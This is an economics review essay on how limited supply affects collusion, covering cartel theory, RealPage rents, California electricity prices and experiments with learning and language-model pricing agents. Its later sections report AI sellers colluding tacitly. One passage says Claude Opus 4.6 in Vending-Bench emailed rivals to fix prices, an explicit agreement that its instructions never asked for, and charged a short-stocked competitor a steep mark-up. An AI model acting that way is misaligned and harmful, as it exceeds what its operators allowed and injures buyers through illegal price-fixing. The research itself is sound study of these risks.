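When each of the three sellers has 33 units, there are 99 units for 100 buyers. Any seller can charge $1 and sell out whatever the others do, so none has a reason to charge less. The price is a scarcity rent and would be the same if the sellers didn't know about each other.

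An observer who saw only the prices could not tell this market from a cartel whose members have 60 units each. In both, three sellers charge the most that buyers will pay and nobody undercuts. But each cartel member leaves about 27 units unsold, although selling them would cost it nothing, while the sellers in the shortage sell all their stock.

Idle capacity alongside a high price rules out a pure scarcity rent, but it doesn't prove collusion. With 40 units each, the three sellers have 120 units for 100 buyers. If they accepted whatever price the market set, it would fall to zero. But each seller knows that its rivals can serve only 80 buyers, and that it can earn $20 by charging the other 20 the full $1. It will never charge less than 50 cents, because even selling all 40 units would then earn less than $20. No single price is stable, so in equilibrium the sellers vary their prices unpredictably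 between $0.50 and $1, and buyers pay 60 cents on average. Economists call this unilateral market power, since each seller acts alone and considers only the current round. Only the increase from 60 cents to $1 would require collusion.

In the model, limits on individual sellers' capacity make collusion easier as long as the sellers together can supply more than the 100 buyers need. Once they have fewer than 100 units in total, they have nothing to gain from colluding.

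### More sellers, unequal sellers and changing demand

In the example, all buyers are willing to pay up to the same price, so a cartel sells as much as a competitive market would. Usually a higher price drives some buyers away, so the two effects of limited capacity no longer cancel out. In *Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, Brock and Scheinkman (1981) found that adding sellers of a fixed size can first strengthen a cartel and then weaken it.

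Suppose the most that the 100 buyers will pay is spread evenly from $0 to $1, and each seller has 20 units. A cartel would charge 50 cents and sell 50 units. Three sellers have only 60 units, which they would sell at 40 cents in a price war. Each would then earn $8 a round instead of $8.33, so the punishment is weak, while a seller who undercuts the cartel earns $10 in that round. Collusion therefore requires a δ of at least 0.83. With a fourth seller, a price war pushes the price down to 20 cents and the threshold falls to 0.63. With five sellers it is 0.56. Beyond five, adding sellers mainly reduces each member's share of the cartel's profit, and the threshold rises again, to 0.58 with six and 0.69 with eight. A cartel thus needs enough spare capacity for a price war to reduce profits substantially.

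The division of capacity among sellers also matters. Compte and colleagues show that when the smaller sellers together can't serve the whole market, the threshold for δ equals the largest seller's share of total capacity. With 100 buyers and 120 units, the threshold is 0.33 if three sellers have 40 units each, 0.50 if they have 60, 30 and 30, and 0.67 if they have 80, 20 and 20. The largest seller gains the most by undercutting, and the others have too little capacity to punish it effectively. This formula assumes that market shares stay constant, but the analysis of more general strategies also finds that inequality hinders collusion when capacity is tight. When capacity is ample, inequality can make collusion easier. For example, the threshold is 0.67 for three sellers with 100 units each, but 0.50 if one has 200 and the others have 50 each.

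A merger can therefore make collusion harder even though it reduces the number of competitors. If two of the three 40-unit sellers merge, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.67. But buyers gain only if the merger breaks up an existing cartel, because the merged seller has more power to raise the price on its own, and the average price without collusion rises from 60 to 90 cents.

Compte and colleagues apply the analysis to Nestlé's 1992 bid for Perrier in the French bottled water market, where annual sales were 5.25 billion litres. They estimate that Perrier could produce at least 13.7 billion litres a year, and Nestlé and its rival BSN 1.8 billion each. On these figures, their formula gives a threshold of 0.59 before the merger and 0.74 after it if the merged company had kept both firms' capacity. However, Nestlé planned to transfer Volvic, one of Perrier's main springs, to BSN, which would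 have left two companies of similar size. The European Commission allowed the purchase and the transfer after Nestlé agreed to sell several brands and three billion litres of capacity to a third company. Compte and colleagues object that the Commission paid little attention to how the new distribution of capacity would affect collusion. Transferring capacity to rivals prevents one firm from dominating but also makes the firms more alike.

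The difficulty of colluding also depends on demand. In 1986 Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued that collusion is hardest when demand is temporarily high, because undercutting then wins the most customers. John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington argued in 1991 that it is hardest in recessions, because firms have less to lose from a price war when they expect demand to fall. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, added capacity limits to Haltiwanger and Harrington's model. She found that their conclusion holds when firms have ample capacity, but that collusion is harder in booms when capacity is tight enough.

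A boom uses up the spare capacity that sellers would need to punish one another. If the number of buyers rises to 110, each of the three 40-unit sellers earns 36.7 under collusion and 30 under competition, so a price war costs it only 6.7 a round. If the number falls to 90, each earns 30 under collusion and 10 under competition, so a price war costs it 20.

An older tradition in economics held that excess capacity destroys cartels, which seems to conflict with these results. *Cartel Stability under Capacity Constraints* (1999) defends the older view by adding a condition. Models like Brock and Scheinkman's consider whether a member would cheat, but a firm must also prefer joining the cartel to staying outside it. With that condition included, large cartels can't survive periods of low demand and high excess capacity, and prices fall as excess capacity grows.

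The decision to join a cartel also matters in *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm* (Madio and Pignataro, 2022), which models two large firms and a third with limited capacity. The large firms may prefer to leave out a very small rival because it can't do them much harm. The small firm may also choose to stay out and sell more at the cartel's high price. As the small firm's capacity grows, collusion among all three becomes easier over some ranges and harder over others.

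These theories disagree partly because they model different changes. Adding a seller, enlarging every seller and losing some customers all create spare capacity, but they have different effects on the temptation to cheat, the punishment for cheating and the reward for joining. Anyone who claims that scarcity helps or hurts collusion has to specify whether the number of sellers, their size or demand has changed.

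### Rental markets that are nearly full

An airline can't sell an empty seat after take-off, but a flat, a storage unit or a rented server becomes available again when the customer leaves, so its owner can wait for someone who will pay more. *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) models markets of the second kind, in which customers arrive at random and stay for an uncertain time.

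They find that the gains from collusion shrink as occupancy rises. Normally, some tenants would respond to a rent increase by moving to a rival, and collusion is profitable because it closes off that option. When rivals are nearly full, most of those tenants have nowhere to go anyway. The table above shows something similar. With 34 units, collusion is as easy to sustain as with 50, but it raises the average price only from 96 cents to $1. The model also suggests that landlords compete harder when they can see each other's occupancy, because they can respond to their rivals' current vacancies.

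In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues apply the model to a dispute over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to many American landlords. They disclose that Froeb and Tschantz have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. They call the reward for coordinating "tiny" when average occupancy is 94.3%, as it was in February 2026. The average alone doesn't establish this. If ten equal landlords are each 94.3% full, nine together have room for about half of the tenth's tenants. The argument therefore depends on the model's assumptions about how tenants move and how vacancies vary.

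The best evidence from actual rents is less reassuring. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) compared American apartment buildings with and without pricing software from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software lowered their rents and filled more flats during the recession of 2008 to 2010, which suggests that the software helped them respond to the market. But where more of their neighbours used the same program, they charged more and had more vacancies. Better responses to the market would not produce both higher rents and more vacancies, although differences in costs could.

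Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated how tenants choose between buildings, and tested which kind of pricing best explained the rents. For the period before RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017, the results for each program favoured a model in which its users maximised their joint profits over one in which each maximised its own. They found no statistically significant sign of coordination between users of different programs. They estimated that coordination added $25 a month per flat.

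This is compatible with the claim that high occupancy limits the gains from collusion, since $25 is a small share of most rents, but it counts against the idea that small gains prevent coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and could not establish how the coordination arose. However, the difference between users of the same program and users of different ones suggests that the shared software is a more likely cause than scarce flats.

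### California's electricity crisis

Electricity generation is well suited to studying the combined effects of scarcity and market power, because researchers can estimate each power station's running costs and know its hourly output. California opened its wholesale market in 1998. Five companies bought most of the fossil-fuel plants that the old utilities had to sell, and offered their power in daily auctions. Electricity was too expensive to store, and almost no customers faced the hourly wholesale price, so demand barely responded to it. The average price was $31 per megawatt-hour until May 2000, and $141 in the summer and autumn of that year.

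In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) calculated what the wholesale price would have been if every plant had run whenever the price covered its costs. Wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attribute 21% of the increase to higher production costs and 20% to rents that cheaper plants would have earned even under full competition, since the most expensive plant in use sets the price for all. They attribute the remaining 59% to market power.

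The months from December to April serve as a rough control because supply was plentiful: demand was low and rain had refilled the hydroelectric reservoirs. In those months, the estimated effect of market power was about 2% of spending and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In summer, the effect grew as demand approached the plants' capacity. This supports the view that tight supply gave generators power over the price, but Borenstein and colleagues did not test whether the generators used that power together or separately.

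Puller (2007), in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market*, analyzed prices from 5 to 6 p.m. each day. Scarcity rents alone could not explain these prices, because the five companies rarely ran at full capacity. Each had spare capacity in at least 87% of those hours, and the price then averaged at least $19 above the cost of producing more, so the companies were holding back supply.

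To find out whether they did so jointly, Puller simulated three prices for each day: the fully competitive price, the price that would maximise the companies' joint profit, and the price in a Cournot equilibrium, where each company chooses the output that is best for itself given the output of the others. Actual prices were on average $16.22 above the competitive price and $52.03 below the joint-profit price. They differed from the Cournot price by only $3.28, which could be due to chance. The average could be close to the Cournot price even if two companies colluded while three competed, so Puller also examined each company separately, and again found no evidence of tacit collusion. The companies could raise prices on their own because their rivals were close to their capacity limits and had little extra electricity to sell, much like the sellers with 40 units each.

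The result is less clear for the worst months, June to August 2000, when prices were above the Cournot level but still far below the level that would have maximised joint profit. Puller's simulations also depend on an estimate of how other suppliers would have responded to a higher price. *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand* (2007) leaves the question more open, since market conditions could have supported individual withholding, tacit collusion or both. Orea and Steinbuks (2012) allowed each company's behaviour to vary over time and found that it varied considerably, but was on the whole closer to Cournot competition than to collusion. Most of this evidence suggests that the generators charged well above the fully competitive price without needing to coordinate.

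## What do pricing algorithms and AI sellers do when supply is limited?

Researchers can rerun a simulated market with more supply to see whether prices still rise, which they can't do with a real event like California's electricity crisis. They can also watch how the simulated sellers arrive at a price. Most of these experiments, however, use markets where sellers never run out of stock.

### High prices with unlimited supply

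The standard experiment comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Its market is the one that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later used, with two sellers of similar products, 15 possible prices and no limit on how many customers a seller can serve. Customers can buy from either seller or from neither. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of the customers is

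e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

At the competitive price of about 1.47, each seller gets 47% of the customers and 6% buy nothing. At the monopoly price of 1.925, each gets 36.5% and 27% buy nothing.

The sellers know none of this. They see only the last pair of prices and their own profit, and they learn by Q-learning, which corrects one entry of a table after each period:

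new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ, the value today of a dollar earned next period, is 0.95. An entry of 6.00 rises to 6.03 if the profit is 0.30 and the best estimate in the next situation is 6.20. Because each update includes the best estimate for the next situation, the estimate for a low price gradually comes to reflect the profit lost in any price war that follows. A seller can therefore learn to avoid undercutting without any concept of a rival.

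At first, the sellers choose prices at random to try them all. The chance of a random price falls to 14% after 500,000 periods and below 2% after a million. A seller can't deter a rival that picks prices at random, so collusion can develop only as the randomness fades.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. On average, profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In about half of the sessions at the main setting, each seller's policy was the best response to the other's. Across all settings, sellers that didn't play a best response usually lost less than 0.5% as a result.

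High prices could also result from bad learning, so the experiment included cases where collusion made no sense. In this market, the threat of a permanent price war deters undercutting only if δ is at least about 0.4. When δ was 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and rounding to the nearest available price could account for up to 12 points of the 16. Sellers with no memory of past prices can't punish undercutting, and they also earned little more than rounding would explain. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers than with two, but still substantial. Any of these sellers could have supplied every customer who wanted to buy, so algorithms can reach high prices without a shortage.

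### Two airlines with a fixed number of seats

*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) adds a supply limit to the same model of demand. Two airlines sell tickets for the same route and day in 20 steps, with 1,000 potential customers in each step. Each airline has 440 seats per step, or 8,800 in all. This is far more than a real aircraft holds, but only the ratio of seats to customers matters. If one airline sells out, its customers can turn to the other. Each airline sees the last prices and how many seats both have left.

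The limit raises the competitive price from 1.471 to 1.693, because an airline gains less by undercutting if it can't seat all the extra passengers. The monopoly price remains 1.925. At that price each airline sells only 365 seats per step, so 1,500 of its seats are empty at departure.

In theory, these sellers shouldn't collude at all. Nobody can punish a price cut in step 20, the last step, so both should compete there. If both will compete in step 20 whatever happens, neither has anything to lose by cutting its price in step 19, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. It doesn't apply to the infinitely repeated game of the previous section, which has no last round.

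The researchers trained 100 pairs of sellers with deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the Q-learning table with a neural network, and 100 pairs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. The two sellers in each pair shared no weights, but they learned together, over 1,000 rounds of ticket sales with PPO and 50,000 with DQN. With both methods, prices fell to the competitive level while the sellers were still experimenting a lot, then rose gradually.

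To measure collusion, Friedrich and colleagues calculate how far each seller's profit lies between the competitive level (0) and the monopoly level (1), and combine the two results Δ₁ and Δ₂ into an index:

index = [(√Δ₁ + √Δ₂) / 2]²

The index is 0.2 if both sellers score 0.2, but only 0.1 if one scores 0.4 and the other 0, because a gain for one seller alone is weaker evidence of collusion. Near the end of training, the index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN, well below the profit gains in Calvano and colleagues' market.

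The trained DQN sellers gradually raised their prices during the sale, and both cut them near the end. They had apparently learned that nobody can punish a late price cut, but not that this also removes the reason to keep prices high earlier in the sale. The PPO sellers did roughly the reverse, starting with high prices and slowly undercutting each other.

When Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN seller to cut its price in step 1 or step 9, its rival reacted only slightly and the first seller soon raised its price again. Over the whole sale, the first seller neither gained nor lost from the cut, and its rival lost about 0.2%. They describe this as a scheme of rewards and punishments, partly because the policies they examined always responded to a rival's cut with a lower price. But the punishment is a weak deterrent, because the seller that cut its price ended up no worse off. It would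 also help to know how the sellers respond to a forced price rise, which set off the same "punishment" in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment.

Hiding information from the sellers made little difference. When they couldn't see each other's remaining seats, the index fell by 0.02, to 0.41 for PPO and 0.21 for DQN. When they couldn't see how much time was left, it fell to 0.36 and 0.19. One might have expected a rise, since such sellers can't time a final price cut. Giving one PPO seller 400 seats per step instead of 440 left the index almost unchanged at 0.44, so a small inequality in capacity did not disrupt collusion.

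### Fewer seats, less collusion

Friedrich and colleagues also varied the number of seats, and both kinds of sellers behaved more competitively when they had fewer to sell. In a separate run with no limit on seats, DQN sellers colluded more strongly and responded more sharply to a forced price cut. They also charged high prices from the first step, while sellers with limited seats raised their prices gradually during each sale. This abundance control counts against the idea that the shortage caused the collusion.

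Friedrich and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They picture each seller's profit as a landscape over the two prices, with a peak where that seller undercuts the other. To collude, the sellers have to climb together along the ridge between their two peaks. As seats become scarcer, the competitive price approaches the monopoly price, and the sellers have to coordinate within a narrow band of prices where the peaks seem further apart. The researchers call this an intuition and did not test it separately.

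The balance of temptation and punishment from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. Suppose each step is a separate market in which a seller has either unlimited seats or 440. The demand formula then gives these profits per seller and step:

| | Unlimited seats | 440 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 222 | 305 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 338 | 338 |
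| One seller undercuts the monopoly price as profitably as it can | 412 | 373 |
| Temptation: gain from undercutting once | 74 | 35 |
| Punishment: loss in each later step of competition | 116 | 33 |

The limit halves the temptation but cuts the punishment by more than two thirds. The lowest δ that sustains the monopoly price is the temptation divided by the sum of temptation and punishment, so it rises from 0.39 without the limit to 0.51 with it. The 0.39 agrees with the threshold of about 0.4 that Calvano and colleagues give for this market. In the actual experiment, the limit applies to the whole sale, so an airline that undercuts early can sell more than 440 seats in that step, which makes early undercutting even more tempting.

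Less collusion did not mean lower prices for passengers. With 440 seats, sellers that compete fully still earn 305 per step. On a scale for unlimited seats, where competitive earnings are 222 and monopoly earnings are 338, that would be a collusion index of 0.72, and the PPO sellers' index of 0.43 would become roughly 0.84. The seat limit itself causes most of the increase over 222, but an investigator using the unlimited-seat scale would count all of it as collusion. When each airline has only 365 seats per step, the competitive and monopoly prices are the same, so airlines gain nothing by colluding.

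One weakness of the comparison is that changing the number of seats also changed the size of the price cuts available to sellers. The sellers always chose among 15 prices, spread over the range between the competitive and monopoly prices and slightly beyond. With 440 seats, the gap between neighbouring prices is about 0.023, half as large as it would be without a limit. The DQN sellers still learned to collude when retrained on the wider range of prices, so their collusion did not depend on the narrow range. However, the narrow range could still have affected the ranking of inventory sizes.

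### A market where a limit may help collusion

In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Shidi Deng, Maximilian Schiffer and Martin Bichler tested several learning methods in markets with and without a capacity limit. They report that neural-network learners colluded in every case when capacity was limited. Without a limit, the results were mixed. In the market with Calvano and colleagues' form of demand, some learners colluded and others competed. In the textbook market, where the cheapest seller takes all the customers, one version of PPO sometimes colluded and sometimes competed, while the other methods either always colluded or gave dispersed results.

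If anything, the limit made collusion more dependable. This seems to contradict the airline experiment, but the two markets differ in how many customers a seller loses when it is undercut. In the textbook market it loses all of them, so undercutting is very tempting. A capacity limit reduces that temptation because the cheapest seller sometimes has to leave customers to its rival. In the airline market, a slightly more expensive seller keeps many of its customers even without a limit, so there was less temptation for the limit to remove.

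Both findings could be correct, because undercutting becomes less attractive only after some spare capacity disappears, but sellers still need some to punish each other. Collusion among the three sellers in the previous section followed this pattern, becoming easier as capacity fell from 100 to 50 units and pointless at 33. To test this with learning algorithms, researchers would have to lower capacity step by step, from ample to very short, in both kinds of market.

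### Do the algorithms learn too slowly to matter?

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined in detail how Q-learning works and doubted that the simulations reveal a practical danger. The version in *Management Science* argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a company's goals. It adds that competitors must use the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, give it the same settings and list of prices, and stick with it even though it does worse than the first alternative pricing rule. According to *Artificial Collusion*, this much synchronisation would seem to require an explicit cartel agreement, so competition authorities should worry mainly about people who use software to carry out such an agreement or who program it to collude.

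With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change every hour. The researchers acknowledge this objection about time but add that prices start to rise much earlier.

To answer this objection, Frick tested soft actor-critic, a method that learns about neighbouring prices together instead of one table entry at a time, in the same market without capacity limits. The sellers could reach collusive outcomes within 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly prices. They also colluded less, with profit gains that ranged from 10% to 60% and averaged about 30%. PPO was faster, reaching gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months, but it did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did, so a competitor could exploit it by undercutting.

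Some of Frick's evidence for punishment is also hard to interpret. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of forced price cuts were unprofitable, compared with 36% after 50,000. A cut can be unprofitable because the price is already low, so only high prices and unprofitable cuts together suggest collusion. Sessions with unprofitable cuts tended to have higher profits, but the correlation was weak, at 0.20.

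Pricing software may raise margins faster in real markets than in the simulations. Frick cites a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where prices changed about once an hour. When nearby competitors both adopted pricing software, margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years. They did not change significantly when only one station adopted it. The researchers could not observe which algorithms the stations used, so the study shows that software can raise margins on a realistic timescale, but not that trial-and-error learning was the reason.

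Whether Q-learning is a poor choice for a company depends on when its performance is measured. Calvano and colleagues found very little scope for a rival to exploit it once training is over. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found much more: a seller in their version of the experiment could have earned 17.5% more by playing the best response to its partner. Neither result includes what a company would first lose by experimenting with bad prices for hundreds of thousands of periods. Training the software in a simulator would avoid that loss, but the sellers would then face opponents they had not trained against.

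### Does the result depend on the algorithm?

Later evidence has supported Den Boer and colleagues' objection about synchronisation more than their objection about time. The synchronisation objection fits Calder-Wang and Kim's evidence on rents, where only landlords who used the same program showed signs of coordination.

Even when sellers are identical, whether they collude depends on how they learn. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes work in which Q-learning sellers that kept experimenting enough did not collude. It also notes little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices, which limits what we can conclude about current markets from this line of research.

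Researchers disagree about which learning methods lead to the most collusion. Deng and colleagues found less collusion with methods such as PPO, which learn only from the results of their current policy, than with methods such as DQN, which also reuse older experience. Friedrich and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with PPO at 0.43 and DQN at 0.23. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that both methods could reach prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. The amount of collusion therefore probably depends on the market and settings as well as the method.

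Training settings affected prices in the airline experiment. Programmers often run many copies of the environment in parallel to speed up training. When Friedrich and colleagues did this with a very large number of copies, their PPO sellers quickly settled on competitive prices and kept to them. The researchers suggest that the extra variety made it hard for each seller to work out its rival's policy and adapt to it. A slow learning rate had a similar effect. Both results fit the idea that collusion requires sellers to adapt to each other. They also mean that a choice made to speed up training could determine whether buyers pay higher prices.

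Such decisions can also be deliberate. Carissimo (2025) discusses arrangements in which a third party controls the pricing software of several competitors and can choose the settings that lead to the most collusion. Carissimo considers it an open question how easily algorithms would collude without this orchestration, and proposes that the law distinguish orchestrated algorithms from those that companies configure competitively.

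### Sellers built on language models

Language models weaken both of den Boer and colleagues' main objections. They can set sensible prices from the first round because their training already covers competition and price wars. Competing shops may also use the same model just because it is popular. Experiments with language-model sellers are newer, though, and most don't examine supply.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put sellers based on GPT-4 in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. The sellers could supply any quantity and couldn't communicate with each other, yet they soon charged more than the competitive price. Small differences in the instructions affected how much more they charged. Prices were lower when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, but still above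 the competitive level. The sellers' written reasoning included concerns about starting a price war, which suggests that they anticipated retaliation without first learning about it through thousands of trials.

In Huang and colleagues' test, three sellers set prices over ten rounds, each with a cost of 10 per unit. The cheapest seller won the sale in each round, and sellers that tied for the lowest price shared the profit. Supply was unlimited, so the only scarce resource was the customer. If all three charged 15 in a round, each earned 1.67, while a seller that undercut the others at 14 earned 4. The sellers could also send each other short public messages along with their prices, so any coordination may not have been tacit.

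The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices trended upwards or the winning price stayed at 15 or more. One of five runs was collusive with the basic prompt, and three of five were with the patient persona. A third prompt advised the sellers to value long-term returns but gave them no persona, and none of its five runs was collusive. This fits poorly with the idea that a longer view leads to collusion. However, if the prompts made no difference, a gap of three runs to none would still occur about one time in six, so the experiment provides little evidence about their effect.

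The test also did not check everything the researchers' own definition of collusion requires. That definition requires that a seller gain nothing by deviating, because the others would respond. The count was based only on prices, and the researchers never forced a seller to cut its price to see what the others would do.

Sellers can also avoid competing by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Ryan Lin and colleagues had language-model agents decide how much to produce of several goods. The agents tended to concentrate on different goods until each dominated its own. This resembles territoriality, with products in place of land. But scarcity need not be the reason. A seller can charge more for a good that nobody else offers, even if it has unlimited capacity. Differences in production costs can also lead sellers to specialise without any coordination, because each does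 best with the good it makes most cheaply.

In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, language models run vending machines and order their own stock. In one version, several models compete in the same place and can email each other. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had emailed its competitors and persuaded them to charge the same prices. Its instructions were to maximise its bank balance and did not mention price-fixing. The coordination was therefore unintended, but it was an explicit agreement of a kind that competition law already prohibits.

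Operators in Vending-Bench can reorder stock when it runs out, and a shortage did not lead to the agreement on prices. When one competitor ran short, Claude Opus 4.6 sold it goods at a large mark-up. Claude didn't need to coordinate with anyone to do this, because it had stock and the other operator badly needed some.

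## What do reinforcement learners do when they share a resource that can run out?

The sellers in the pricing experiments each owned their stock, and selling a seat on one flight did not reduce the number of seats on the next. In a shared fishery or pasture, whatever one agent takes now leaves less for everyone later. People mostly limited their total use of such resources only after talking to each other. Reinforcement learners usually cannot talk, so they have to learn any restraint by trial and error.

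### The commons game

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) presents a game that researchers still use to study this problem. Several agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A taken apple can regrow in the same spot, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

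| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Forever |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Suppose a patch has twelve spots and, for simplicity, that they all count as neighbours. If the agents always leave five apples, the seven empty spots together produce 0.7 apples per step. If they leave two, the ten empty spots produce only 0.1. If they leave none, nothing grows there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Leaving five apples therefore yields seven times as much as leaving two, but an agent that leaves an apple can't stop a rival from taking it.

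Agents can fire a beam that removes a rival from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the agent that fires loses a little harvesting time while it aims, and the one it hits can't collect anything until it returns.

Each agent had its own deep Q-network (DQN), saw only the part of the map around it, and learned only from the apples it collected itself. The agents learned independently, but they trained together. When Perolat and colleagues put a single agent alone on a small map, it learned to harvest efficiently without using up the apples. An agent could therefore learn restraint with this method when no rival was there to take the apples it left.

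An agent's reward says little about the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures:

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples the whole group collects per step | 2 if the group collects 2,000 apples in 1,000 steps |
| Equality | How evenly the agents share the harvest | 1 if all collect the same amount, 0.08 if one of twelve collects everything |
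| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect apples | About 500 for a steady harvest, 250 if the harvest is steady but ends at step 500 |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play | 12 if twelve agents play and none hits another |

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. If Rᵢ is the number of apples agent i collects and N is the number of agents, then

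E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

### How fighting restored the stock

At first, the agents moved at random and collected apples when they came across them, so plenty of apples remained. They gained nothing from the beam and soon stopped using it, while gradually getting better at finding dense patches.

From about the 900th game, every agent had become so skilled at harvesting that the apples had no time to regrow. At the height of this collapse, the agents had stripped the map by about step 500, and as a group they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

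The harvest began to recover around game 1,500. The agents had learned that, when apples were very scarce, firing at a rival to remove it left more for themselves. They then began to fire when apples were less scarce too, so peace declined steadily. Meanwhile, efficiency and sustainability rose and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels.

Fighting restored the stock because it reduced the number of agents harvesting. For example, if each of twelve agents gets hit once every 100 steps, each misses a quarter of the game, and only nine are harvesting on average. No agent has to hold back or aim at anything beyond getting more apples for itself. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a similar game, also attributes the recovery to excluding competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

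Perolat and colleagues repeated the training with the beam disabled. The agents often used up the apples before the game ended, and sustainability remained much lower. This is good evidence that the beam caused the recovery. It also suggests why costly fines did not improve the harvest in Janssen and Ostrom's experiment with people. A fine reduces someone's score but lets them keep harvesting, whereas the beam reduces the harvesting itself.

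### Territories and walls

To see whether an agent would learn to hold a territory, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map. It moved around a smaller area than they did but collected more apples, because it harvested that area sustainably. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map.

This matches the theory of economic defendability, since the agent could easily keep others out. But the researchers gave it the advantage that made this possible. On the open map, where every agent had a beam, they describe widespread conflict but no division into territories.

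In another experiment, all twelve agents had beams, and three maps had the same apples in the same places but different walls. On the first map, walls divided the space into regions with one entrance each. The second had two more entrances to each region, and the third had no inner walls. The harvest was least equal where each region had a single entrance. The maps differed in how easily an agent could shut others out but not in their supply of apples, so scarcity can't explain the difference in equality.

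The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the harvest for a long time, although its lead eventually faded. On a fourth map, which also had single entrances, one region had denser apples that regrew faster, and the early leader stayed ahead. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage. Exclusion therefore lasted longest when an area was both easy to defend and better than the alternatives.

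### Why does everyone end up fighting?

Perolat and colleagues also tested whether an agent harvests more by firing the beam or by not firing it. They had trained policies of both kinds play together in different proportions. A Schelling diagram of the results plots the average harvest for each choice against the number of other agents that don't fire.

After 3,000 games of training, an agent that fired did better than a peaceful one whatever the others did, so the only Nash equilibrium was for everyone to fire. But the group's average harvest was highest when seven agents were peaceful. An agent that stopped firing would have moved the group towards that outcome but done worse itself.

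The incentives changed during training. After 500 games, replacing a fighter with a peaceful agent reduced everyone else's harvest. After 3,000 games, the effect depended on how many agents were already peaceful. Once more than five were, replacing another fighter helped the remaining fighters, who had one fewer rival, and hurt the peaceful agents.

The result resembles the Hawk–Dove game when the prize is worth more than the harm from losing a fight. A defeated agent misses 25 steps and returns unharmed, so the risk of losing does little to deter fighting. The equilibrium is also limited to the two policies compared, which exclude, for example, harvesting lightly and firing only at those who take too much.

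The agents learned when to fire and which area to hold, but the designers gave them a weapon that does no lasting damage and carries little penalty for using it. A fishing boat or a program waiting for a processor may have no equivalent.

### Does scarcity start the fighting?

In the commons game, the agents stopped using the beam when apples were plentiful and returned to it when apples ran short, which suggests that scarcity led them to use it. However, they had also trained for longer by then, and Perolat and colleagues did not vary the regrowth rate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) provides a more direct test.

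In the Gathering game designed by Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect apples from the same place. Each apple returns after a fixed delay, no matter how many are left, so the agents can't permanently exhaust the supply. An agent can remove its rival from the game for a set time by hitting it twice with a beam. Leibo and colleagues varied both the delay before apples return and the time a removed agent stays out, and trained a new pair of DQN agents under each combination for 40 million steps.

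The agents fired more when apples returned slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples returned faster than one agent could collect them, even the agents most inclined to fight did not learn to do so. This abundant condition serves as a control and shows that scarcity caused the aggression in this game. A temporary shortage was enough to cause it, even though the apples were never at risk of running out for good.

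Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fought more, since removing a rival brings rewards only later. So did agents with larger neural networks. Leibo and colleagues explain that this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In a second game, where two wolves hunt together, cooperation was harder to learn, and larger networks made the agents more cooperative. A more capable learner can therefore master whichever behaviour is harder, which may be aggression or cooperation depending on the environment.

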